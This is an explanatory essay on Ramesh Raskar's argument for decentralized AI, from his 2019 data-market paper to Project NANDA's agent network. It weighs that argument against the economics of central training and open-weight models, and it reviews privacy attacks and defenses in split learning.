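# Ramesh Raskar's case for decentralized AI

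## Who Raskar is and how his argument developed from 2019 to 2026

Ramesh Raskar, an associate professor at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an academic advocate of decentralized AI, which is artificial intelligence built and run with data, computing power and control spread over many owners. Today's leading AI systems are each built by a company that gathers the data, trains a model in large data centers and sells access to the result. Raskar wants hospitals, firms, cities and individuals to take part in AI while keeping their own data and machines. His argument has changed considerably since 2019, when he was writing about how to price a hospital's X-rays. By 2026 he was giving talks about software agents that trade with each other.

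Raskar worked on imaging before he turned to decentralized AI. He studied engineering in Pune, earned his doctorate at the University of North Carolina and worked at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories before founding the Camera Culture group at MIT in 2008, according to AI Engineer's *Ramesh Raskar*, a speaker biography. At MIT he pioneered femto-photography, an ultrafast imaging technique that records light in motion and lets a computer reconstruct objects hidden around a corner. This work contributed to his Lemelson-MIT Prize in 2016. MIT Media Lab's *Ramesh Raskar* also lists more than 100 US patents, a period leading innovation teams at Facebook, and co-inventions including split learning, the most relevant to his case for decentralized AI.

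Split learning is a response to data silos, which are stores of data, such as one hospital's records, that others cannot use for legal, commercial or technical reasons. Suppose five hospitals each hold too few X-rays to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy law stops them from pooling the images. One solution is federated learning, in which a coordinating server sends every hospital a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images and returns only the changes to the model, and the server merges the changes and starts another round. Split learning instead divides the neural network in two. The hospital runs the first layers on its images and sends only their output to a partner, which runs the remaining layers. With either method the raw images stay in the hospital, but someone still has to run the coordinating server or the remaining layers. Over the years, Raskar's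 argument focuses more and more on who that should be.

### From data markets to Web3, 2019 to 2023

In *Data Markets to support AI for All* (2019), Raskar, Praneeth Vepakomma, Tristan Swedish and Aalekh Sharan objected that data was concentrating in large firms and that startups and small organizations could not compete without it. They proposed a data market in which owners sell data, or the use of it, to those who build AI. They argued that this would let a small firm specialize in one piece of a problem and buy the data it lacked.

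Most of the paper concerns what that data is worth. Its example is a diagnostics company that wants labeled X-rays from several hospitals and has to decide what to pay each of them, when data from one hospital's patients may be far more informative than data from another's. The paper lists four reasons why owners do not share their data: they lack incentives, sharing is laborious, they do not trust the buyer, and regulation makes it difficult. It also notes that collecting data will often cost more than the data would sell for, and that a company's data can reveal its trade secrets.

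The paper never uses the phrase "decentralized AI", and some of its proposals are fairly centralized, such as a set of national server "nodes" for exchanging data, modeled on stock exchanges. But it also includes a principle of neutral pricing, which outlasted its other ideas. Under this principle, every buyer should have access, so that no player, large or small, can price the others out. The paper is weak evidence because it maps out problems for discussion and doesn't report an experiment or a working market.

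During the Covid-19 pandemic, Raskar led Safe Paths, a set of open-source contact-tracing tools. The platform was still in beta when MIT News described it in *Safe Paths* in April 2020. A phone app, PrivateKit, recorded where its owner had been and kept the record on the phone. If a patient with Covid-19 agreed to share a location trail, health officials used a second tool, Safe Places, to redact it before broadcasting it. The app could then compare the patient's trail with its owner's and alert the owner to any overlap. Raskar's rule was that location history should leave a phone only with the owner's direct consent.

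The project's white paper, *Apps Gone Rogue* (2020), set out three stages. Users would first log their own locations. In the second stage, they would learn whether they had crossed paths with a diagnosed carrier, without any external cloud collecting their information. The system would need no central entity only in the last stage. In the April 2020 version, health officials still handled patients' location trails, and the team planned to add split learning later.

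Safe Paths also shifted Raskar's main concern from large technology firms, which had worried him in 2019, to the state. When World Summit AI asked him in July 2020 for his biggest fear about AI, he said that without proper data privacy it "could enable brutal global dictatorship with unprecedented inequality, biases and surveillance" (*An Interview MIT Media Lab, Associate Professor, Ramesh Raskar*, 2020).

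Few sources show how his argument developed over the next three years. The events that MIT Media Lab lists for him in 2020 and 2021 are mostly about the pandemic, including webcasts on contact tracing and sessions on vaccine uptake and a new vaccination card. He also took part in TEDxMIT in December 2021. In May 2022 he and Tavpritesh Sethi gave a talk in India. IIIT-Delhi's *Making Invisible Visible with Data, ML and Devices* (2022) describes the talk as covering the use of data, machine learning and new sensors to find hidden patterns in health care and the environment. That subject is closer to his imaging work than to any argument about who should control AI.

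The phrase "decentralized AI" appears in October 2022 in MIT Media Lab's *Research Deep Dive* (2022), which lists Raskar among three people opening an afternoon on "Decentralized Society + Web3." Web3 is its supporters' name for a web rebuilt on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement so that no one party has to run them. The afternoon's three themes were decentralized AI, digital currencies, and computational privacy and security. An undated program description, MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized Society*, has the same three themes and the goal of "planetary-scale Decentralized AI." The Media Lab's event list shows nothing by Raskar on the subject in 2023.

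### The white paper and the talks of 2024

Given that history, people understandably took decentralized AI to mean AI on a blockchain. On May 23, 2024, Raskar spoke at EmTech, an MIT Technology Review conference. The organizer's blurb, *Decentralized AI* (2024), defined the subject as systems that "use blockchain technology" to distribute, process and store AI data and models across a network. The MIT Media Lab's project page, also titled *Decentralized AI*, mentions the same talk but describes blockchain more narrowly, as one of two mechanisms for making AI development verifiable (the other is federated learning).

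The fullest statement of the position, *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, departs further from the blurb. Nine people at the Media Lab wrote this white paper: Abhishek Singh (first author), Charles Lu, Gauri Gupta, Nikhil Behari, Ayush Chopra, Jonas Blanc, Tzofi Klinghoffer, Kushagra Tiwary and Raskar (last author). The paper is undated, but it cites web pages accessed on June 3, 2024, and the notice for a talk that August links to it, so it probably dates from that summer.

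The nine authors count Web3 among several technologies that prepare the ground for decentralized AI but are insufficient on their own. Blockchains, they write, leave several problems unaddressed and have mostly served monetary purposes such as cryptocurrency. They also consider federated learning insufficient because, although it keeps data local, a central party still orchestrates the work and the method covers only the training of models. They want to keep some of the cryptography that blockchain developers use, and they borrow from blockchains the idea of well-resourced "super-nodes" that would guard the network against bad actors. The EmTech blurb, by contrast, had defined decentralized AI in terms of blockchain.

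They argue that decentralized AI needs solutions to five problems, and they coin a name for the goal of each solution. Raskar presented the same five problems on August 26, 2024 at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The abstract, MBZUAI's *Unlocking Decentralized AI and Vision* (2024), pairs each problem with something from Web3 that a solution would have to go beyond.

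| Problem | What it asks for | Name of the goal | What it has to go beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Using sensitive data without exposing it | Breachless | Accounts under pseudonyms |
| Verifiability | Letting participants check that a contribution, computation or identity is genuine | Trustless | Distributed ledgers |
| Incentives | Rewarding those who contribute data or computing power | Brokerless | Game theory and speculation |
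| Orchestration | Deciding who works together, on what and when, without a central coordinator | Coordinatorless | Protocols by which computers reach consensus |
| Crowd UX | Giving ordinary users an interface through which to find and use the parts | Frictionless | Exchanges |

The abstract still describes integrating all five "into the Web3 framework," but the white paper does not. Perhaps the two were written for different audiences. Either way, Raskar's public descriptions of the idea in 2024 were less settled than the white paper suggests.

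The table also gives a measure of how far he had come since 2019. Pricing data, then nearly the whole subject, is now one part of the third problem. Orchestration is the newcomer, and it was the theme of his talk at a Media Lab roundtable on July 29, 2024, "The GOD AI: Global Orchestration of Decentralized AI." According to the summary in MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized AI Round Table 1* (2024), he proposed an architecture to connect separate decentralized AI systems, each of which would keep its autonomy and govern its own data, without central oversight. (The acronym sits oddly with the proposal.)

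By autumn the network had become the main theme. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Decentralized AI Summit* (2024), held on October 11 with 1,322 people signed up, was subtitled "The Internet of AIs with Edge Compute, Siloed Data, Agents, and Data Markets." Two months later, MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized AI* (2024) announced a roundtable with three working groups, on privacy standards, orchestration standards and agentic AI. The event description still mentioned data markets, but no working group was dedicated to them.

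### From data to agents, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal for its owner by taking actions, including dealing with other software. In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Dylan Walsh reports Raskar's example of a 70-year-old pre-diabetic woman in rural India who wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. She tells her agent, which buys the train ticket, bargains for a hotel room within walking distance of a clinic and arranges a menu that suits her condition. To do this, it has to deal with agents that belong to other people and companies. Raskar uses the term "agentic web" for a network in which agents with different owners find each other, exchange information and trade.

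Project NANDA, short for Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture, was created to build open infrastructure for that network. Raskar founded it in 2025 with Gunjan Sinha as co-founder, according to the conference notes on Raskar and Gorskikh's *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (2026). Two events at MIT that year reflect the change of subject. In April, Raskar joined a panel that Vana (2025) lists as "The Beginning of the New Era - Internet of AI Agents," and in July, Project NANDA held a two-day summit on moving from an "intranet" of agents to an internet of them.

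The project's main technical proposal, *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), appeared the same month. It described an index through which agents could find, identify and authenticate one another. Its 18 authors include Singh and Chopra from the white paper, as well as staff of Akamai, Cisco and Dell. The title refers to the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. Raskar returned to EmTech in November, and the organizers' *The Dawn of the Agent Economy* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) announced NANDA as the "DNS of the agentic web" and did not mention blockchain.

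In 2026 he presented this version of the argument in New Delhi, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit, and at the AI Engineer World's Fair, where he and Maria Gorskikh of NANDA gave the "Bazaar Era" talk. In an undated report for MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, Walsh describes another recent talk in which Raskar urged companies to worry less about building agents for particular tasks and more about the identity services, reputation checks, insurance, and small stablecoin payments that agents will need. Stablecoins are digital currencies pegged to ordinary money, and they run on blockchains, so blockchain technology remains part of his proposal as a way to pay.

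Raskar's argument moved from a company buying records from a hospital in 2019 to one agent buying a service from another in 2026. In between, Singh and colleagues still listed the valuation of data as an open challenge. Throughout, Raskar has objected to a single party owning the place where the exchange happens. This objection appears in the neutral data market, the plan to remove the central entity from Safe Paths, and the white paper's "coordinatorless" network. The NANDA index is likewise supposed to list other developers' agents along with the project's own.

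Raskar does not call for an end to large AI companies. Singh and colleagues write that centralized and decentralized systems should coexist, and that nobody should promote decentralization artificially where centralization works better. In April 2025 Raskar presented decentralized AI as the next step after centralized AI, not its rival, according to the summary of The People's AI podcast episode *Decentralized AI from the Academic POV, w/ MIT Media Lab's Ramesh Raskar* (2025). He is not confident that this step will happen. In the talk that Walsh reports, he said that "nine out of 10 paths" lead to agents under corporate control.

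### Raskar's interests

Raskar has professional and business ties to the field he is promoting. He advises Vana, the company that presented the podcast. Vana's network lets people pool their personal data to train AI models and own a share of the result, which is close to what Raskar and his co-authors recommended in 2019. Vana's two founders met in Emergent Ventures, a Media Lab class where Raskar taught. He still helps the company think about AI research questions, as Zach Winn reports in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models trained on their data*. Vana co-founder Anna Kazlauskas spoke at the July 2024 roundtable, and MIT Media Lab lists Vana as sponsor of a dinner at the April 2025 summit.

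MBZUAI also introduced him in 2024 as a founding partner of C10Labs, an AI venture studio in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A venture studio starts and backs new companies, so a partner in one may gain if startups supply the services that agents need. Intel and Delta Blockchain Fund sponsored the October 2024 summit, where projects could present on the main stage and meet investors.

His MIT program raises money from companies as well. Sponsoring the research that supports NANDA costs $50,000 per theme, on top of membership in the Media Lab's consortium. *MIT Decentralized AI Program*, an undated Media Lab brochure, offers members a role in writing the standards for decentralized AI. Gold membership includes one working group, Platinum two, and Diamond five and a seat on the steering board. This is a common way to fund standards work, but an awkward one for a program that aims to keep control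 from gathering in a few hands. These ties are a reason to give more weight to tests by people outside Raskar's circle than to his own accounts, or Vana's, of how well the idea works, though they don't show that he is wrong.

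## Whether AI needs to move beyond a few large developers

Raskar's case against central AI starts with where the data is. Developers get data by scraping the web or buying it through brokers, and scraping misses most health care data, as Singh and colleagues point out in the white paper. That data sits in silos at hospitals and research labs. In finance, each bank sees only its own customers, so a fraud that passes through five banks may look harmless to each of them. Companies in a supply chain could forecast demand better if they pooled their sales and stock figures, but some would be sharing with competitors.

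Singh and colleagues don't measure how much AI would gain from any of this data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the more concrete example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster works under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A large developer would have had little reason to build those models, and the communities might well have refused to give it the recordings.

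The white paper also makes four complaints about central control. Large stores of data invite breaches, such as the one in which hackers obtained data on nearly 7 million people from 23andMe, a genetic-testing company. A small group at firms such as OpenAI and Google makes decisions for everyone who uses their products. Developers profit from work they did not pay for, which led to lawsuits over the image generator Stable Diffusion and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Finally, platforms lock users in, a complaint for which the paper cites a book by Chris Dixon, a venture capitalist who invests in blockchain companies. Raskar's own example, in the talk that Walsh reports, is the phone market, where people with new ideas for a phone have to work within existing architectures.

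Some of these complaints could be addressed without decentralized AI. A central developer could settle the lawsuits by paying for licenses. Better security would reduce breaches, and it isn't obvious that hundreds of small clinics would guard their records better than one large company. The complaint that a few people decide for everyone is the hardest to address without spreading control.

### Why earlier distributed systems fall short

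Volunteer projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home have already spread computing over many owners. The public donated spare computer time to search for alien radio signals and to simulate proteins. Singh and colleagues object that these projects had no sophisticated way to check or reward the work, and that scientific computing may need less privacy than AI on personal data. Open-source software is a limited precedent for a different reason. Anyone can copy code for free, but machine learning also needs data, computers and network capacity, which their owners often cannot give away.

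Singh and colleagues object to federated learning's central coordinator and its narrow focus on training. They also object that it ties data to computing power, so a clinic with useful records but no suitable hardware cannot easily take part. Newer peer-to-peer versions remove the coordinator but still deal only with training.

Even some advocates of blockchain warn that using it does not guarantee decentralization. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls blockchain a counterweight to AI's tendency to centralize, but says that decentralization depends on how people design and govern the system.

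According to the white paper, the distributed training that large developers already do inside data centers works well when the machines are trusted, synchronized, fast and alike. Decentralized AI gives up all of those conditions, which is a large part of the case for central developers.

### The case for central developers

When many machines train one model, each works on part of the data and they regularly combine their updates. Data centers have fast links for this, but home internet connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, each exchange of updates would take about eight days for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000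 years.

Engineers have found ways around most of this delay. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine takes up to 500 training steps on its own before it exchanges updates, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of participants. With eight participants instead of one, a developer needs 1.5 times as much computing power to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies that requirement by 1.5, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a central cluster. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet feasible, but a company that can afford a data center has little reason to use this much extra computing power.

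Large companies can also pay for more attempts. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. A lab with less computing power finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Efficiency can make up some of the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

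A known developer is also easier to hold responsible. Governments can monitor a few companies with large data centers far more easily than thousands of computers in different countries, and Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on this. Singh and colleagues concede that a decentralized system lacks an obvious party to hold accountable. In *Reimagining Decentralized AI*, Shadmy and Ligett (2024) argue that decentralized machine learning needs legal as well as technical development to fulfill its promise.

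The white paper accepts that central systems will remain, provided that participation stays simple, open and impartial, so that dominant institutions "rise and fall based on merit." It therefore does not call for giving up these advantages. The disagreement is over which tasks need many owners.

### Whether local knowledge has to stay local

Singh and colleagues compare the debate to the one between free markets and central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument against planning in 1945. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarizes it, the knowledge an economy needs is scattered in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Much of it is local and tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it as a rule. A planner cannot collect it, and conditions change before the planner can react. Prices solve the problem by showing people what is scarce,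 so they can adjust to one another without knowing why it is scarce. If medical or commercial knowledge is like this, Raskar has a good reason to want AI to have many owners.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a conclusion less favorable to Raskar's case. They start from the principle that organizations should put knowledge and decisions in the same place, which they set out in their workshop slides (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025). Suppose a shop manager knows from experience what sells on a rainy Saturday. Headquarters lets her choose the stock because she can't easily pass that knowledge on. If an AI system learns it from her shop's records, headquarters can choose the stock itself. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, says that AI in the model makes local tacit knowledge transferable and lets headquarters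 process more of it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that can favor decentralization. Hitzig's affiliations on the slides include OpenAI, which might benefit from centralization, although the pair do not present centralization as good news. They warn that economic centralization can bring political centralization. Brynjolfsson made a similar point in *The Turing Trap* (2022), arguing that power is spread out when many people hold knowledge in their heads, and that moving this knowledge into machines makes it possible to concentrate power.

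This research supports Raskar's fear of concentration more than his claim that central AI lacks what it needs. If a central system can obtain knowledge that is spread among many people, the spread is no longer a reason to decentralize control. Obtaining it may still be difficult, because people may not want to share what they know. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside companies, cites research on why employees hold back, including the effort of writing things down for a central repository and a lack of trust. It suggests that a central store could make employees share even less. But its evidence for a federated alternative is a prototype with no measurements of business benefit, and it says the right choice depends on the workplace.

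### Whether central models have reached their limits

The Media Lab's project page on decentralized AI, at least part of which dates from May 2024 or later, makes a stronger claim, that centralized models "are reaching their limits." If the claim was about general ability, it was wrong, because models have continued to improve quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the earlier trend.

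It could still be right about fields where the data is private. Medicine is Raskar's main example, and in October 2026 Microsoft published a large test of diagnosis in *Science*. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the benchmark. An AI system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A second model, the "gatekeeper," replies from the full case and invents a realistic result if the case doesn't include the test. A third model judges the diagnosis.

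Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the study does not compare MAI-DxO with a hospital team.

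The system got these results without a network of hospitals. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator" that has an AI model simulate a panel of clinical experts, as Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026) explains. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the method raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models from several providers by 11 percentage points on average. It did so by organizing the work better, without training on new patient records. The white paper had predicted a shift from single models to systems of cooperating parts, and argued that no one organization could be expected to own all the parts. MAI-DxO fits the prediction better than the argument, because one company can assemble such a system from models it builds or rents.

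The result is weaker evidence about patients in other places. The hard cases come from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital, and the emergency cases from MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Both hospitals are in Boston. Diseases, available tests and the quality of records differ elsewhere, so a system that does well on Boston cases could do worse for someone like the pre-diabetic woman in rural India in Raskar's example. The Media Lab page warns of this kind of failure when it criticizes "one-size-fits-all models." The study also used simulated cases to measure diagnoses and did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients, but it would also take place at Beth Israel Deaconess.

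Other tests give a more mixed picture. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compares four models on patients from one emergency intensive care unit. Using data from the first 24 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right top diagnosis in 64.7% of cases. A model made for critical care and DeepSeek V3.1, a general model, both scored 68.5%. None of the four did better with the patient's complete record. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found models accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possible ones. Neither study shows that training on many hospitals' records would fix these weaknesses. To show that, a trial would have to train the same model with and without those records, then test both versions on patients from hospitals outside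 the training data.

Microsoft seems to think private records are still worth having. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a health care model that the company is developing with the Mayo Clinic, using the clinic's health data, for use first within Mayo. This is good evidence for Raskar's view that valuable data sits in silos. It also shows that a large developer can get such data by signing a contract with its owner, at least when the owner is a large, well-equipped hospital, though small clinics may not get such an offer.

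### Mainframes, PCs and $3 trillion of data centers

Raskar expects more people to be able to take part in AI as the cost of computation falls. "Right now, we are in the mainframe era of AI," he said in the talk that Walsh reports. Mainframes were the large central computers that organizations shared before individuals could own a personal computer (PC), and he expects AI to make the same shift. Singh and colleagues see an early sign of this in PCs with built-in AI chips that can run models locally.

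The largest technology companies are investing heavily in centralized computing. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The figure includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, and the companies may be building too much. But it suggests that cheaper computation has not yet reduced the demand for large data centers, since developers can use each fall in cost to train larger models.

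Training over the internet is the most direct test of whether many small owners could replace those data centers. Epoch AI estimated that, as of December 2025, the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that the gap would close in about five and a half years at those rates.

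Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, mainly because the networks would have to attract so many machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely this decade to catch up with the frontier, which is also advancing.

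Running AI on machines in more places would not necessarily give more people control over it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could train a model across several of its own data centers to get around the limits of local power supplies. The computing would be decentralized, but the company would still control it. The same problem arose in the PC era, when millions of people owned their computers but most of those computers ran Microsoft's operating system.

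Trask makes a bolder version of the comparison in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, arguing that networks of smaller models already beat every frontier system on speed, accuracy and cost. MAI-DxO offers some evidence that a well-organized system can beat a single model. It doesn't show that small owners can supply the models in such a network, and a fair comparison would have to give the frontier model the same help. Raskar's forecast seems more plausible for using AI than for training it, because a person may soon run a capable model at home, but a large company will probably have trained it.

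### Open-weight models

Some models are already open-weight. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose learned parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep using it even if the developer changes its prices or closes. This answers much of Raskar's complaint about lock-in without requiring thousands of strangers to train a model together.

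The best open-weight models are moderately less capable than the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

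Other measures differ somewhat. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed by four months on average, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may explain the difference, so the private tests may be a better guide for a hospital with unusual cases.

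For many users, price matters more than a few months' delay. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes large savings once an open model can do a given task. But it describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Users of open-weight models also depend on someone else to train the next one. Amazon, which released Ergo, is one of the five companies behind the $3 trillion in commitments.

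Control of the data has spread much less than control of the models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases are fuller, such as a model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and published with its data and code. But publishing everything doesn't work for patient records. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it further on its own patients' records without sending them anywhere. To also train it on records from four other hospitals, it still has to persuade those hospitals to take part.

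## Whether private data can be used and paid for without being collected

A hospital that wants to train a model on neighboring hospitals' records has to let those hospitals take part without handing the records over, and usually has to offer them something in return. Raskar's group has worked on split learning, which keeps the records where they are, and on a data market that pays their owners.

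### How split learning works

Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, adapted the method to medicine, with Raskar as last author. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest version, a radiology center and a server agree on a "cut layer" and train the network together in rounds:

1. The center runs a batch of X-rays through its own layers, up to the cut.
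2. It sends the resulting numbers, known as smashed data, to the server, along with the correct diagnoses.
3. The server runs the remaining layers, measures the error in the predictions and adjusts its layers to reduce it.
4. The server sends back the gradient at the cut, a list of numbers showing how a change in each of the center's outputs would have changed the error.
5. The center uses the gradient to adjust its own layers, and the next round begins.

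The server never receives an X-ray, but it receives the diagnoses, which can be as sensitive. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore proposed a U-shaped version, in which the center also keeps the last few layers. The server returns its output to the center, which measures the error itself. In another version, a radiology center and a pathology lab each run their own first layers on data about the same patients, and the server joins the two outputs.

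The paper's experiments measured accuracy, computation and network traffic. With 100 participants, split learning required 0.15 teraflops of computation from each, compared with 29.4 for federated learning, where everyone trains a full copy of the model. In a test of network traffic with a different model, split learning used more than federated learning with 100 participants (6 gigabytes each, compared with 3) but less with 500 (1.2 gigabytes each, compared with 2.4). The images came from CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, not from patients. The paper did not test whether a server could reconstruct the images from the smashed data.

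### How a server can rebuild the images

Two years later, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed that it could. Their attack works because the server chooses the gradient it sends back, and so controls what the hospital's layers learn.

A dishonest server uses public images of the same general kind as the private ones to train an encoder, which turns images into codes, and a decoder, which turns the codes back into images. It also trains a third network to tell the encoder's codes apart from the hospital's smashed data. The server then ignores the diagnosis task and sends gradients that train the hospital's layers to produce data the third network classifies as the encoder's codes. After a few thousand rounds, the smashed data looks like those codes, and the decoder can turn it into close copies of the private images.

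The public images don't have to match the private ones closely. Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt celebrity portraits using a more varied collection of faces, and handwritten digits using public data with the target digit removed. They report consistent results on images of skin lesions. Inferring a single fact is easier than reconstructing a whole image. The researchers' server inferred the gender of the people in the photographs with over 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than a full reconstruction took.

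Vepakomma and others had already proposed a defense called NoPeek, which penalizes the hospital's layers for producing outputs that correlate with the raw images. The penalty competes with the training signal, and a dishonest server can make that signal stronger. Pasquini and colleagues scaled the signal up 25-fold and overcame even very heavy penalties. With an honest server, penalties that heavy would have stopped the model from learning its task.

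Pasquini and colleagues thought hospitals would have difficulty catching a server that behaves this way, because no hospital sees the whole network and the server can send fake results that look like progress. Khan and Michalas (2025), who review attacks and defenses in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, are more optimistic about detecting this attack, which often disrupts training enough for participants to notice, but less optimistic about detecting its successors.

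Many of the later attacks never interfere with training. In the attack described in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), the server follows the rules while separately training its own imitation of the hospital's layers, so the hospital has nothing to detect. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists nine passive attacks and three active ones. A hospital can protect itself somewhat from the 2023 attack by keeping more layers, but it then has to do more of the computing, and avoiding that work was the main attraction of split learning.

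### Defenses in 2026

Language models are harder to protect than image models because they learn to predict the next word. The "label" for a patient's note is therefore the same note shifted by one word, so a server that can predict the labels can read the note. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, using banking requests, customer service queries and mental health conversations. They scored each attack by how many of the original words it recovered, with 1 meaning all of them. Without a defense, the strongest attack scored between 0.95 and 1 on all four models they tried.

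Adding noise to the data barely helped, and the strongest attack still scored above 0.8 in every case. NoPeek brought the score below 0.8 in three of twelve cases, but all three resulting models were useless. Jin and colleagues' own defense, PrivPair, uses a pair of small networks that never leave the data owner. One disguises the smashed data before it goes to the server, and the other corrects what the server returns. PrivPair cut the strongest attack's score to between 0 and 0.27, with the highest scores on the mental health conversations. When a single owner trained the model, PrivPair lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on the two classification tasks and lengthened training by about 40%.

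These are good results, but the attack was trained on undisguised data. Jin and colleagues argue that a server would have to train its attack this way, because it has no access to the network that applies the disguise. A server that could imitate that network might attack more successfully.

In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach for images. The data owner compresses its smashed data with a fixed random projection, which permanently discards some of the information. They report that this makes reconstruction up to seven times worse while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy. The method also cuts traffic up to 32-fold but has no formal privacy guarantee. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a defense for medical images, was tested more narrowly, only against attackers who trained on first-round data and did not adapt as training went on.

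Khan and Michalas found that most defenses assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer private data from what it receives. That assumption may be reasonable when a university hospital runs the server under contract, but it is a poor one for the open network of strangers that Raskar wants to build. Federated learning has similar weaknesses, although Pasquini and colleagues judge that split learning leaks more. With both methods the raw data never leaves the hospital, but that doesn't establish that the data is private.

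### Encryption with many keys

Encryption offers stronger protection. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. Cihangiroglu and colleagues say cryptographic methods require orders of magnitude more computation. In two encrypted versions of split learning that Khan and Michalas reviewed, the server ran only one layer, which saves the hospital little work.

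Computing on encrypted data is harder when the data has many owners. If two hospitals encrypt their patient counts with the same key, a server can add the encrypted counts and get an encrypted total. If each hospital uses its own key, decrypting the sum with either key gives a meaningless result. The hospitals could share a key, but then each could read any of the other's encrypted records it obtained. Otherwise, they must exchange key material through more complicated protocols. Singh and colleagues point out that this adds to the computation, especially because neural networks do more than add and multiply. The problem also arises whenever the answer for one patient depends on other patients' data, as in a network that links treatments to outcomes. In their 2024 white paper, Singh and colleagues called secure computation over decentralized data "practically infeasible."

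### Bad data and free riders

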